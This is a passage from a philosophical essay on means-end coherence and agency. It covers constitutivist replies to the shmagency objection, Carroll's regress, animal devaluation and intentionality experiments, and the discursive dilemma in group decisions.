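Ferrero can reply that humming is a poor comparison, because the woman does not use the standards of humming to decide whether to hum, whereas anyone who asks whether to be an agent has to use the standards of agency. But he admits that someone who asks this might find that she has no reason to be an agent. If she then took steps to stop being one because of this discovery, she would be responding to a reason, which is what she had just learned she had no reason to do. Ferrero takes this to suggest that the question may not be legitimate, but it could equally be a legitimate question with an answer that nobody can act on.

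He also accepts that his argument does not refute the sceptic. It shows that nobody can coherently argue for indifference to agency, but it does not show that such indifference would be a mistake.

### Reasons and those who can have them

Silverstein thinks that constitutivists should stop talking about inescapability. Anything he does to leave his office is something he does while in it, but he can still leave. Similarly, we can leave agency only by acting, but this does not prevent us from leaving or from asking whether we should.

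His own defence starts from the point, which he credits to the philosopher J. David Velleman, that the shmagent's question is ambiguous. It may come from an agent who is wondering whether to remain one. People ask this when they consider taking a nap or having a general anaesthetic, and a soldier may ask it before throwing himself on a grenade. An agent can answer these questions by applying the norms of agency, and sometimes the answer is to stop being an agent for a while. That answer does not undermine the norms. If the norm of action were to seek pleasure, for example, the best way to follow it might well be to stop thinking about pleasure and go to sleep.

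Alternatively, the question may come from something that is not an agent. Silverstein argues that it then makes no sense, because only something that can act for reasons can have reasons to act. For example, nobody wakes up for a reason. A guest asleep in Broome's burning hotel can't consider the matter and decide to wake, although it would be very good if he woke, and someone else may have a reason to wake him. Enoch might say that shmagents have reasons for shmaction instead. Silverstein replies that we could just as well declare that rocks perform "ractions", which would not give rocks any reasons.

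Enoch answers that "Why should I be an agent rather than a shmagent?" makes sense without first settling what sort of being is asking. Silverstein thinks it seems to make sense only because we hear it as an agent's question. So they disagree about what reasons are. If something can have reasons that it could never act on, Enoch's question still stands. Otherwise, Silverstein has a good answer to it that does not depend on there being any reason to be an agent. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* likewise argues that the nature of agency could ground authoritative reasons for agents even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

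The two sides end the exchange closer than they seem. Enoch doubts that norms can get their authority from anything except other norms, but according to Silverstein he allows that there may be another kind of explanation. Constitutivists could say that to be a reason is simply to be related in the right way to the constitutive feature of action, much as to be water is to be H₂O. Someone who accepted this could not sensibly ask for a further reason to care about reasons.

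It is hard to accept if the constitutive feature is taking the means to one's ends. People would then have a reason to do anything that helped them achieve an end, so a politician who intended to kill her rival would have a reason to buy poison. This is the bootstrapping problem again. To avoid it, constitutivists need a richer account of agency that somehow excludes murder. But the more they include in agency, the easier it is to imagine someone who lacks it and gets on well anyway.

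Ferrero's defence runs into a similar difficulty. He distinguishes the general *concept* of agency, which involves choosing, intending and responding to reasons, from particular *conceptions* of it, such as Korsgaard's. He claims only that the concept is inescapable, and grants that it may be too thin to yield substantive norms. A shmagent who rejects only a particular conception can still be an agent in the general sense. Student 3 may be such a shmagent, if a theorist has built transitivity into their conception of agency.

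Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, applies the objection to structural rationality. Constitutivists usually want to explain, for every agent, why rational norms apply and why they have force. Leffler imagines a sophisticated being that is very like an agent but was never one by the constitutivist's standards, rather than an agent trying to stop being one. Rational and moral norms seem to bind this being too, but constitutivists can't explain why, since it lacks the feature that, on their account, gives the norms their force. This is a serious problem if such a being is possible. For means-end coherence it may not be, since Finlay and Worsnip would both deny that a being with no tendency to take the means to its ends could have intentions.

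### Could anyone give up means-end reasoning?

Whether this being is possible also matters to one of Korsgaard's arguments, which is against people who accept means-end requirements but no others. Suppose someone recognises no practical reasons. Korsgaard argues that whatever could persuade her to accept means-end requirements could also persuade her to accept further ones, such as moral requirements. So nobody can accept means-end requirements alone, and since having no practical reasons isn't an option, we have to accept the further ones.

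In *Practical Nihilism*, Millgram (2022) thinks that opting out of agency is an option, and defends the view that there is no such thing as rationally working out what to do. Much of his evidence concerns how rarely people check whether their means work. For centuries, doctors treated patients with remedies that did nothing or did harm. Historians have blamed the placebo effect, pressure to conform and the expense of medical training. Millgram adds that the doctors did not care very much whether their methods worked, even when they cared a great deal about their patients. A recent example is the injection of medical cement into fractured bones. Two careful trials found it no better than a placebo, but spine surgeons still testified at a conference that it had relieved the pain of patient after patient.

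Millgram also considers childbirth. In nineteenth-century England a mother died in roughly 0.5 to 0.75 per cent of births. He multiplies this rate by the larger family sizes of earlier periods and estimates that a woman's lifetime risk of dying in childbirth was 3 to 5 per cent, though sixteenth- and seventeenth-century births seem to have been more dangerous. A girl could have reasoned that sex might kill her, that she did not want to die, and that she should therefore abstain, but we are descended from people whom this reasoning did not stop.

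This last example is weak evidence about means-end coherence. Not wanting to die is much weaker than intending to avoid every risk of death, and many women presumably wanted children. The doctors were not incoherent either. They were mistaken about what bleeding does, but they intended to cure their patients, believed that they had to bleed them to do so, and intended to bleed them.

The doctors are more of a problem for Finlay's theory of intention. If intending to cure someone involves tracking whatever would cure him, doctors who never checked their results were tracking very little. Finlay could say that they were tracking what they believed would work. But the less a person's efforts respond to signs of success and failure, the less we explain by saying that he is aiming at anything.

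Even if Millgram is right that people are very bad at finding means, it does not follow that they could decide to stop looking for them. The surgeons with their cement were still trying to relieve pain. A man who resolved to stop reasoning about means in order to have a quieter life would be adopting a means to that end. He might, though, lose the habit without deciding to. Millgram notes that simple actions such as lifting a cup rely on machinery refined over millions of years of evolution, so the man might still drink from a cup in front of him, but he would not go to the kitchen to fetch one. It is hard to see what would remain of his ends, apart from a few reflexes and habits. Millgram also acknowledges that his own argument relies on claims about what our mental equipment is for, and that these claims depend on our grasp of means-end reasoning.

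### The tortoise on the train

A puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895 shows what is wrong with the idea that people take the means to their ends because they have the further end of being coherent. On this view, perhaps evolution gave nearly everyone a desire for coherence, and the shmagent is a rare person who lacks it.

In Carroll's story, a tortoise accepts two premises but refuses the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles asks the tortoise to accept a third statement, that if the two premises are true, so is the conclusion. The tortoise accepts it and still does not draw the conclusion. Achilles now has three premises and needs a fourth statement to connect them with the conclusion, and so on forever. At some point the tortoise has to *infer* something, and accepting another premise is no substitute for that.

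The philosopher James Dreier applied the puzzle to action. His rule, as Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, quotes it, is that if you desire something and believe that an action will get it, you ought to do the action. Take the woman who means to catch the 8.15 and believes that she has to get up now. Suppose that she lacks any tendency to go from ends to means, and a friend tries to help:

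1. The friend persuades her to adopt a second end, that of taking the means to her ends.
2. Getting up is now a means to two of her ends, because it would help her catch the train and would also count as taking the means to an end.
3. But she was not moved by seeing that getting up was a means to the first end, and nothing has changed that would make her respond to its being a means to the second.
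4. If the friend gives her a third end, that of taking the means to the second, the same thing will happen.

So the tendency to take means to ends can't be one more end. Peter Railton discusses the same kind of regress for reasons in general. If people needed a further reason before responding to any reason, they could never respond to one. Raz makes a related point about intentions in a reply to his critics, *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005). We sometimes intend to form an intention, but if we always had to, we would never form any.

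The regress shows that anything with effective ends needs a capacity to go from ends to means that is not itself an end. This is a problem for the suggestion that coherence rests on a universal desire. Such a desire would have no effect in someone who lacked the capacity and would be unnecessary in someone who had it. This conclusion also fits Worsnip's dispositional account of intending an end.

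It does not show that the capacity always works. The woman may have the capacity and still fail to use it this morning, perhaps because she was up all night. Her friend needs to give her a new end only if she lacks the capacity altogether.

The regress also does not show that she has a reason to use her capacity for means-end reasoning. Dreier concludes that means-end reasoning has a special status, because without it nobody could act on reasons at all. But a capacity can be necessary for responding to reasons without giving anyone a reason to use it. People need a capacity to infer in order to follow an argument, but that does not give them a reason to believe the conclusion of every argument whose premises they believe, since some of the premises may be false. Similarly, if needing the capacity for means-end reasoning were enough to give people a reason to take the means to their ends,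 a poisoner would have a reason to buy arsenic, which is implausible.

### Explaining the mistake without a reason

The man on the windowsill still seems to have made a mistake. If his mistake was to ignore a reason to be coherent, it is hard to say what that reason could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it would have to apply to beliefs and intentions at once, and the reasons for these seem to be of different kinds. A reason for a belief is evidence that it is true, while a reason for an intention has to do with what someone wants or what is worth doing. The fact that coherent people get more done is at best a reason to have a coherent disposition, and a reason to have a disposition is not a reason to act on it every time.

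Raz has a further argument against treating coherence as a reason. Suppose that a person has a reason to meet the wide-scope requirement, and so either to give up the end or to take the means. Taking the means would meet the requirement, so Raz argues that she has a reason to take them, which gives the would-be murderer a reason to buy poison after all. Broome replies with someone who has a reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon. Eating the lunch in front of him would prevent hunger, and so would killing himself, but he surely has no reason to kill himself. Raz answers that he may have one so weak that it would be absurd to mention it. But then the murderer's reason might also be too weak to matter, which makes it less alarming. Raz can reply that the cases still differ, because avoiding hunger is worthwhile and the murder is not.

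Raz concludes that ends do not give people reasons, and that incoherence is a malfunction. A woman might say that she has resolved to buy a car and agree that she can't buy it without making an offer, but say that she never intends to make one. Something has gone wrong whether or not she ought to buy the car. Raz locates the fault in how her mind is working, not in the result, because she may be better off without the car if it is a bad one. Similarly, a would-be murderer who never gets round to buying the poison shows an "executive defect", even though it is good that he fails. Being good at achieving one's ends is part of being successful as an agent, and Raz thinks that the capacity for rational agency is valuable even when particular uses of it are not.

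In the reply to his critics, Raz adds that there is no special principle about means and ends. A smoker may intend to quit and believe that the only way is to stop at once, but not yet intend to stop because he is still working up the nerve. Raz does not think the smoker is irrational yet. If Raz is right, the definition of means-end incoherence covers some people who are functioning perfectly well, though defenders of the definition could say that the smoker does not believe he has to form the intention *now*.

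A malfunction explains why we criticise the man on the sill, but not what he should do about it. Niko Kolodny, whose view the encyclopedia describes, tries to explain why coherence seems to have authority over what we do. When we say "you ought to get up, since you mean to catch the train", we are usually talking to someone who already thinks she has good reason to catch it, and reminding her that, by her own lights, she has reason to get up. On his view, coherence itself only seems to have authority, because her reasons have it if she is right about them, and nothing does if she is wrong.

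This works well for people who act on their own judgement, but it is harder to apply to those who become coherent by going against it. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman intends to kill her boss and knows that she ought to give up this intention. Instead, she forms the intention to poison the office coffee, which she believes is necessary for the murder. She is no longer means-end incoherent, but she has not followed her own judgement, so Kolodny needs another way to explain what has improved, though he might reasonably deny that anything has.

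Markos Valaris holds that the standard is intrinsic to intentional action. A pianist who plays a wrong note in a sonata has failed at what she is doing, whether or not she had any reason to play the sonata. Likewise, someone who is on her way to post a letter but knowingly walks away from every postbox is failing by the standard of what she is doing. On a view like this, the standard applies to everyone who acts, including the murderer, without giving anyone a reason to continue. The view's implications are less clear for the man on the sill, who has not begun to leave.

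Michael Bratman argues that people have a reason to govern their own lives, and that being coherent is part of governing oneself. Unlike Korsgaard's appeal to the threat of losing one's agency, his argument covers a single lapse, because a person who intends an end but refuses the necessary means fails to govern herself on that occasion, however well she does otherwise. Bratman can also answer the shmagent objection. Enoch asks why anyone should care about being an agent, and Bratman replies that self-government is worth having. But he has to assume this and cannot derive it from the nature of agency. He may also have to accept that the murderer has some slight reason to buy the poison, since that is one way of governing himself.

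### A poisoner and a mother

Raz gives the example of Annabel, who has a two-year-old child and cares only about her career. Feeding the child is not one of her ends, and she does it only when its crying disturbs her or to avoid prosecution. Annabel plainly has a reason to feed her child, and therefore a reason to buy food. If she comes home without any, she ignores a very serious reason, but she need not be incoherent. She may be excellent at taking the means to the ends she has, and nobody would doubt that she is an agent.

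A man intends to poison his uncle and knows that to do so he must buy arsenic today. If he buys it, he is coherent, but his coherence does not give him a reason to buy it. If he stays at home, Finlay will say that he no longer intends the murder. That may be a conceptual truth about intention, but it doesn't help him decide what to do.

So whether a constraint is part of the concept of an agent is a separate question from whether it has authority. If Finlay is right, means-end coherence is part of the concept but has no authority. It might instead have authority without being part of the concept, if Bratman is right about self-government and people who fail to govern themselves can still act. To show that coherence has both features, someone would have to explain why what makes the poisoner an agent also gives him a reason to be coherent, but not a reason to buy the arsenic.

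## Rats and wasps: what makes an animal's behaviour intentional

Raz's Annabel can say what her ends are, but a rat that presses a lever and then goes to the food tray cannot. Two explanations fit the rat's behaviour. It may want food and have learned that pressing the lever produces it, or the sight of the lever may simply trigger the movement because food has followed that movement in the past. Only the first explanation involves an end and a means. We can't tell which is right by watching a hungry rat, because both predict that it will press the lever.

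### A food that has gone bad

The predictions differ once the rat stops wanting the food. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. They then paired one of the foods with illness, so that the rats came to dislike it. In the experimental group this was the food the rats had pressed for, and in the control group it was the free food. When both groups got the lever back, pressing no longer produced anything, and the experimental group pressed less than the control group. A second experiment, which alternated the two foods within each session instead of giving them on separate days, had the same result.

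The control rats had also been ill and had come to dislike a food about as strongly, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats couldn't have learned during the test that the lever now led to something nasty, because pressing it produced no food. They had to put together two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. If the sight of the lever had merely triggered the movement, putting the rats off the food away from the lever should have made no difference to their pressing.

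The rats did not stop pressing altogether, and the remaining presses may have been habit. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes a later study by Adams in which some rats made 100 rewarded presses before the food was spoiled and others made 500. The rats with less training then pressed less, but those with more training pressed just as much whether or not they had come to dislike the food.

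Long training does not always have this effect. Rats that could choose between two actions with different rewards stayed sensitive to the value of the food despite extensive training. Klossek and colleagues found something similar in 42 children aged three and four, who touched pictures of butterflies to see clips from two cartoons. The experimenters then showed the children the same three clips from one cartoon five times, to make them tire of it. Children who had always been able to choose between the two butterflies then preferred the one that had produced the other cartoon. Children who had seen only one butterfly at a time showed no such preference, although they had earned about as many clips.

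*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* refers to a long series of studies that replicated Adams's result. But in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had just had access to alcohol still pressed less for it after at least 100 training sessions, though individual rats varied. The evidence about human adults is also mixed. One experiment found that overtraining made people insensitive to the value of a reward, but several attempts to replicate this finding failed. *The evaluation of devaluation* suggests that many of the apparent habits in these experiments were not habits, because the procedure hadn't really put people off the reward and they were still pressing for a snack they liked.

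### Two criteria

Heyes and Dickinson made experiments of this kind the basis of a general test in 1990. As Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, restate it, we should explain an animal's action by its intentions only if there is experimental evidence that the action comes from a belief and a desire that interact rationally. *GOALIATH* calls the two parts of the test the belief criterion and the desire criterion:

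- Belief: the animal shows that it knows how its behaviour is related to the outcome.
- Desire: the animal shows that it wants the outcome.

An experimenter can test for the belief by changing what the behaviour brings about, and for the desire by changing how much the outcome is worth to the animal. Rats' lever pressing passes both tests. Hurley explains in *Making sense of animals* that rats press less when pressing no longer produces food, but they go on approaching the place where food usually arrives even when doing so stops the food from coming. Their approach behaviour therefore fails the belief test, though it does change with the food's value.

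When rats come to associate sugar with nausea, they immediately approach it less, but they keep pressing the lever for it until they encounter the sugar again. Hurley remarks that they have to be reminded that they no longer like it, even though in some sense they already knew. They resemble Worsnip's man who never thinks about his intention and his belief at the same time. The rats apparently have the information they need to stop pressing, but it has not yet reached whatever controls their pressing.

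In their test, Heyes and Dickinson treat sensitivity to means and ends as part of what makes behaviour intentional. They would not count a rat's behaviour as intentional if it lacked this sensitivity, so no rat could show that intentional action can occur without it. In this respect their view resembles the conceptual answer. But we cannot tell from the concept alone whether or when rats act intentionally. The same rat may press a lever intentionally after 100 rewards and out of habit after 500, and only an experiment can show when the change occurs.

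Heyes and Dickinson's test is not a test of means-end coherence, since the overtrained rat fails it by continuing to take the means when it no longer has the end. A man who sets out for the shops on a Saturday and finds himself driving to his office has done something similar. We would say that he did not intend to go to the office, but we would hardly doubt that he is an agent. Heyes and Dickinson can say the same about the rat, since their test applies to pieces of behaviour and not to whole animals.

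Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff object that no single experiment can refute a claim about what an animal believes, because we can always change our other assumptions instead. Heyes and Dickinson agree, and give an example. A researcher who makes hungry rats thirsty, expecting them to want a sugar solution more, might find that they work no harder for it. He would be wrong to conclude that their behaviour was not intentional, because rats do adjust to the change from hunger to thirst if they have previously tasted the solution when thirsty. Still, Heyes and Dickinson think it is more dangerous to explain away every failed test. People are inclined to see purposes even in sunflowers that turn towards the sun, so a serious theory has to say when explanations by purpose are unacceptable.

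Allen (1995), in *Intentionality*, is more generally suspicious of fixing definitions before doing experiments. Before chemists had a precise definition of gold, they sorted samples by colour, density and hardness, and they revised the classification once they understood atomic structure. Defining gold by its colour would have settled in advance a question they needed to investigate. Allen thinks a scientific concept of mental states should develop in the same way. He is discussing states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires, but the point applies equally well to intentional action. It is a good reason not to treat the two criteria as final, though they could still serve as rough tests to start with, as colour, density and hardness did for chemists.

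### Chicks that had to walk away from their food

Heyes and Dickinson take their example of behaviour that fails the belief criterion from an experiment with chicks. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put 40 hungry chicks, four days old at the start, one at a time into a long alley with a familiar food cup. For half the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. Walking towards the cup therefore moved it further away, and a chick could reach it only by walking away from it. For the other half, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so these chicks could reach it by walking towards it, but had to walk further than usual. Each chick had 100 one-minute trials over ten days.

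| What moved | Success when the chick had to walk away | Success when it could walk towards the cup |
|---|---|---|
| The cup and everything else the chick could see | 22% | 94% |
| The cup alone | 35% | 99% |

Most of the chicks that had to walk away chased the cup instead, some so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger turned the apparatus off, they reached the food almost every time, so they weren't weak, and they plainly responded to the food.

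Allen and Bekoff suggest that success on about 30 per cent of trials might have been enough to maintain a chick's belief that approaching the cup leads to food. Heyes and Dickinson reply with the record of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food and pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, got food again, and resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had believed that pecking brought food, getting food *without* pecking should have weakened that belief, but getting food this way made it start pecking again.

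This is a good reply about the pigeon, but it is less clear that all the chicks were like the pigeon. When only the cup moved, the chicks at first got better at going to a piece of glitter tape that marked the spot where they would meet the food. Later they got worse, because they began turning towards the cup too soon. One chick, whose whole surroundings moved, learned to sidestep along the alley with its head up, ignoring the cup until it was level with the tape above it. It got the food on 54 of its last 60 trials. Whenever it lowered its head too early, it chased the cup away as the others did.

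Hershberger still attributes intentions to the chicks. He thinks that a chick chooses what to approach, and that its muscles then work automatically to make what it sees match what it intends to see. Normally this brings the food nearer, but in the experiment it drove the food away. On this account the chick has an end but cannot choose the means. Heyes and Dickinson would deny that its approach is an intentional action. They agree with Hershberger that the chick can't choose the means, but disagree with him about whether a creature must be able to do so to intend something.

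Some recent theories of the brain extend an idea like Hershberger's to all behaviour. They explain both perception and action as ways of reducing the mismatch between what an animal expects and what happens. If expectations could fully replace desires in explaining behaviour, it would be harder to see what separate tests for belief and desire were measuring. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, think such theories may unify a great deal but leave important parts of behaviour unexplained.

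### The wasp at her burrow

Philosophers have more often illustrated mindless behaviour with a digger wasp. The wasp paralyses a cricket to feed her young, drags it to the mouth of her burrow, leaves it there and goes in, apparently to check that all is well. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket inside. But if someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is underground, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the usual version of the story, she does this for as long as anyone keeps moving the cricket. The story, which Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made famous, suggests that the inspection is only a fixed routine triggered by leaving the cricket at the entrance, rather than a sensible precaution.

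The story goes back to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 that he had moved one wasp's cricket forty times with the same result. But Fabre also described another colony whose wasps took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Fred Keijzer traced the later research in *The Sphex Story* (2013) and found that the results had always been mixed. Digger wasps do not normally repeat the routine endlessly, and when they do, there are other ways to interpret it. For instance, if a paralysed cricket has moved, something may have disturbed it, so it might be worth checking the nest again.

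So the wasp is a weaker contrast with the rat than the story implies. The story can still serve as a thought experiment, since we would have little reason to say that a creature that repeated the inspection forever, whatever the circumstances, inspects the nest *in order to* keep it safe. But only observation can show whether any actual wasp is like this, and for about a century people who retold the story seldom checked. Even a wasp that changed her routine would not pass Heyes and Dickinson's test unless someone showed that she changed it because of what the inspection achieves.

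### Davidson's dog

Davidson would not accept that even the lever-pressing rat has beliefs. In *Rational Animals* (1982) he discusses the philosopher Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, and the dog stands barking at the foot of the oak. Davidson gives two main reasons to doubt that the dog believes the cat went up the oak, though it is natural to say so.

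His first reason is that beliefs come in networks. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? It is hard to know what would settle this. Davidson thinks a creature can believe something about a *tree* only if it has many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and that they burn, though no particular one is required. We have no reason to think a dog has so many.

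The second is a more ambitious argument:

1. To have beliefs, a creature must understand that a belief can be mistaken. If I think there is a coin in my pocket and find the pocket empty, I am surprised, because I realise that what I believed was false.
2. To understand this, it must have the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, it must be able to interpret what others say, because only communication gives it the idea of a world that is the same for everyone, whatever they each believe.
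4. So creatures without language have no beliefs.

Davidson admits that he does not know how to prove that the contrast between belief and truth could come only from communication. The first step is also doubtful, because the dog might be mistaken, and might even change its behaviour when it sees the cat in the maple, without having any thoughts about its own thoughts.

Allen replies to worries like the one about the oak. A dog that believes a squirrel has run up a tree doesn't know that squirrels are related to rats, so our word "squirrel" has implications that the dog would miss. But if we find out by experiment what dogs can and can't tell apart, we can say which implications to leave out. The description might be long, but Allen sees no reason in principle why we couldn't give one. This seems right, although it shows only that we could describe a dog's beliefs if it had any.

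### Islands of practical rationality

Hurley agrees with Davidson that someone who acts for reasons must be able to combine ends and means flexibly and to make mistakes. But she denies that this takes language or general concepts. An animal can try another means when one fails, and it can use one means for several ends. It can also recognise, without thinking that its perceptions are misleading, that what it is doing is not a good way to get what it wants. If so, an animal can correct itself without the concept of belief, and Davidson's first step requires too much.

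Humans can usually apply a pattern of reasoning learned in one setting to others. Hurley thinks an animal may have reasons that work only in certain settings, which she calls islands of practical rationality. In her hypothetical example, a monkey that sees that A dominates B and B dominates C can work out that A dominates C, but can't work out that one tree has more fruit than another by comparing each with a third. She also describes experiments in which low-ranking chimpanzees competing for food were more likely to go for food that a dominant chimpanzee had not seen being hidden. Other chimpanzees took no account of what a helpful human had not seen. Perhaps chimpanzees can reason about what others have seen when they are competing but not when they are cooperating.

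People have islands of practical rationality too. They find Wason's card problem much easier when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet some requirement, so that solving it means looking for cheats. For Hurley, the difference from other animals is that people's language gives us evidence of general abilities that they don't always use.

Hurley thinks flexibility alone is not enough to make behaviour intentional. A thermostat also does different things in different circumstances to reach the same temperature. But if a room stays at 17 degrees when we wanted 20, nothing in the thermostat's own workings makes this a failure to reach 20 rather than a success in reaching 17. Hurley thinks animals can make real mistakes because their control systems are more complex and because evolution has given those systems functions. She grants that she has no conclusive argument for this,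 but points out that it is just as hard to explain what makes a human count as breaking one rule rather than following another.

Her best example is a chimpanzee called Sheba, who could point to either of two dishes of sweets. Another chimpanzee got the sweets in the dish Sheba pointed to, and Sheba got those in the other. To get more sweets she had to point to the smaller pile, but she kept pointing to the larger one much more often than chance would predict. The psychologist Sarah Boysen then replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned. Sheba immediately began choosing the smaller number and getting the larger reward. When the sweets came back, she returned to pointing at the larger pile.

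Sheba may be the closest animal parallel in these experiments to the man in the burning hotel. She seems to want more sweets, and her success with numerals suggests that she knows how to get them, yet when she can see the sweets she does the opposite. There are two ways to explain this without calling her incoherent. She may be unable to stop herself from pointing at a big pile of food, like a man whose muscles are locked by terror. Or she may have access to the relevant reason only when she is using numerals, in which case she lacks the relevant belief when she is looking at sweets.

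Hurley prefers the second explanation because of a later experiment that offered five chimpanzees a dish of sweets and a numeral together. If the trouble were an irresistible pull towards food, the pull should have been especially strong here, since a numeral has no appeal of its own. But three of the five did as well as they had with two numerals. The other two did no better than chance, one usually picking the sweets and the other the numeral. This is some evidence for Hurley's view, but with so few animals, different chimpanzees could easily have failed for different reasons.

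If there are islands, the coherence an agent needs may be quite local. We can say that a rat presses a lever to get pellets without supposing that it could use the same kind of reasoning to find its way out of a maze. The rat would do badly by Davidson's standard, which is coherence across a creature's attitudes as a whole.

### Another kind of agent?

Some philosophers accept that animals act but deny that they act in the way people do. Marcus claims in *Rational Agency* that a person who does something for a reason judges that the reason makes it worth doing, and that this judgement connects the reason with the action. Dogs presumably make no such judgements. On this view a dog that chases its own tail is non-rational, whereas a person who refuses the means to her ends is irrational. Marcus says the most significant challenge for his view is to explain what a dog is doing when it runs downstairs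 because its master has called.

The devaluation experiments make this challenge harder to dismiss. The rats combined information about means with a change in what they wanted, rather than simply reacting to the lever, and any account of animal action has to accommodate this. Marcus could reply that human reasoning still differs in kind, because people can ask themselves whether an end is worth pursuing, and nothing in the experiments suggests that rats can.

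Hegarty (2025), in *Practically Rational Animals*, rejects both the view that only creatures with concepts of themselves can be rational and the view that an animal's rationality has nothing to do with self-consciousness. He argues that if an animal reasons about means in a way that involves individual innovation, it is probably self-conscious. This leaves open which animals, if any, reason in this way. A rat that presses a lever it has been trained to press is not innovating, so the claim does not apply to it.

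### Jays and raisins

Animals' choices can also be intransitive. In *Intransitive Preferences in Hoarding Gray Jays* (2001), Thomas Waite offered jays raisins at different distances inside a tube, where going further in presumably felt more dangerous. The jays preferred one raisin at 28 centimetres to two at 42, and two at 42 to three at 56. Transitivity requires that they also prefer one raisin at 28 centimetres to three at 56, but they did not. Like Tversky's students, they seem to have weighed one large difference differently from two small ones.

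Whether this makes the jays irrational depends on what we mean by "rational". Alex Kacelnik's *Meanings of Rationality* (2006) distinguishes three senses. In the philosophical and psychological sense, an animal is rational if it arrives at its beliefs or actions by reasoning. In the economic sense, it is rational if its choices are consistent, as if it were maximising some quantity, however it arrives at them. In the biological sense, it is rational if its behaviour maximises its fitness, roughly its success in passing on its genes.

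The jays' choices were irrational in the economic sense, at least if nothing relevant about the birds changed between choices. That condition matters because a bird that takes risks for food only when it is hungry may look inconsistent to someone who does not know when it last ate. In 2004, Kacelnik and two colleagues found that adding a poor third option changed starlings' choices between two others, but that the effect appeared or disappeared depending on how well fed the birds were.

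Intransitive choices need not be biologically irrational either. In 2007 Alasdair Houston and colleagues showed with a mathematical model that an animal can violate transitivity while maximising its fitness. Behaviour can also be biologically rational without involving any reasoning. Chicks that run straight towards food usually get it, and the experiment with the moving cup was needed to show how little they understood about getting it. Heyes and Dickinson insist on this point because evolution can make behaviour look intelligent in ordinary circumstances whether or not the animal understands what it is doing.

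The jays' choices therefore do not yet refute the claim that an agent's preferences must be transitive. A defender of that claim can say that the birds were only reacting to raisins and distances, and had no preferences that could be inconsistent. An experimenter could test this by making raisins unpleasant to the jays and seeing whether they still went into the tube. If they refused to enter the first time they were offered the tube again, it would be harder to deny that they had been going in because they wanted raisins, and so harder to dismiss their circular choices.

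## A committee of three: how majority votes produce incoherent group intentions

Someone can defend the jays' consistency by denying that they have preferences. Nobody would deny that a committee's members have preferences, but we can still ask whether the committee itself intends anything. If it does, it can be incoherent even when every member is coherent.

Priya, Owen and Maud run a village hall that has been shut since the roof began to leak. One evening they vote on three questions.

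| | Reopen the hall by spring? | Possible only if we decide tonight to borrow? | Borrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | yes | yes | yes |
| Owen | yes | no | no |
| Maud | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Owen thinks that donations will pay for the roof, so he sees no need for a loan. Maud agrees with Priya that reopening would take a loan, but she would rather sell the building. None of them has reasoned badly, yet according to the minutes, the committee will reopen the hall, can do so only if it decides tonight to borrow, and will not borrow.

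If these resolutions are the committee's intentions and beliefs, it is in the same position as the man in the burning hotel. But he may have been too absorbed in his song to connect his thoughts, whereas the secretary can read all three resolutions aloud. The members can all agree that the resolutions conflict and still vote the same way again, because none of them has a reason to change sides. If Worsnip's doubts about clear-eyed incoherence apply to groups, this committee does not intend to reopen the hall, even if its minutes record a resolution to do so.

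### From courts to committees

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found the same pattern in courts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) uses their example of three judges in a contract case. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and his behaviour breached it. One judge accepts only that there was a contract, another accepts only that there was a breach, and the third accepts both. If the judges vote on liability, the defendant wins by two votes to one. If they vote on each condition separately and apply the law to the results, he loses.

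Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. Any group that has to answer connected questions can face the same general problem, which List and Pettit call the discursive dilemma. The group can follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its answers consistent and sometimes overrule a majority.

The problem also arises when either of two conditions would be enough for a decision. In an example from *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), a court must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess. One judge accepts the first ground, another accepts the second, and the third accepts neither. Two judges therefore favour a retrial, but a majority rejects each ground. A committee could adopt a means without an end in the same way, if one member wanted a loan for the roof, another wanted it for a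 piano, and a majority opposed each purchase. This would be odd, but a committee with no end could not violate means-end coherence.

The hall committee has more freedom than the court. Once the judges accept both conditions, the law allows them only one verdict. On the wide-scope reading of means-end coherence, the committee could either borrow or give up its plan to reopen. List and Pettit similarly point out that a group can restore consistency in its judgments by overruling the majority on a premise instead of the conclusion.

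### Why no voting rule solves the problem

It is tempting to blame majority voting and look for a better rule. List and Pettit prove that no rule for turning members' judgments into group judgments can satisfy all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of opinions the members might have, provided that each member's own opinions are rational.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which opinions, so two members could swap all of theirs without changing the result.
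- **Systematicity:** the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.
- **Collective rationality:** for every statement under discussion, the group accepts either it or its negation, but not both, and it also accepts whichever of these statements follow from those it accepts.

The theorem covers any group of two or more people who have to judge two independent statements and whether both are true. The contract case shows how the proof works for three people:

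1. Take the statements "there was a contract", "there was a breach" and "there was not both a contract and a breach". Exactly two judges accept each one.
2. By anonymity, it doesn't matter which two. By systematicity, the rule must treat all three statements alike, so the court accepts all of them or none.
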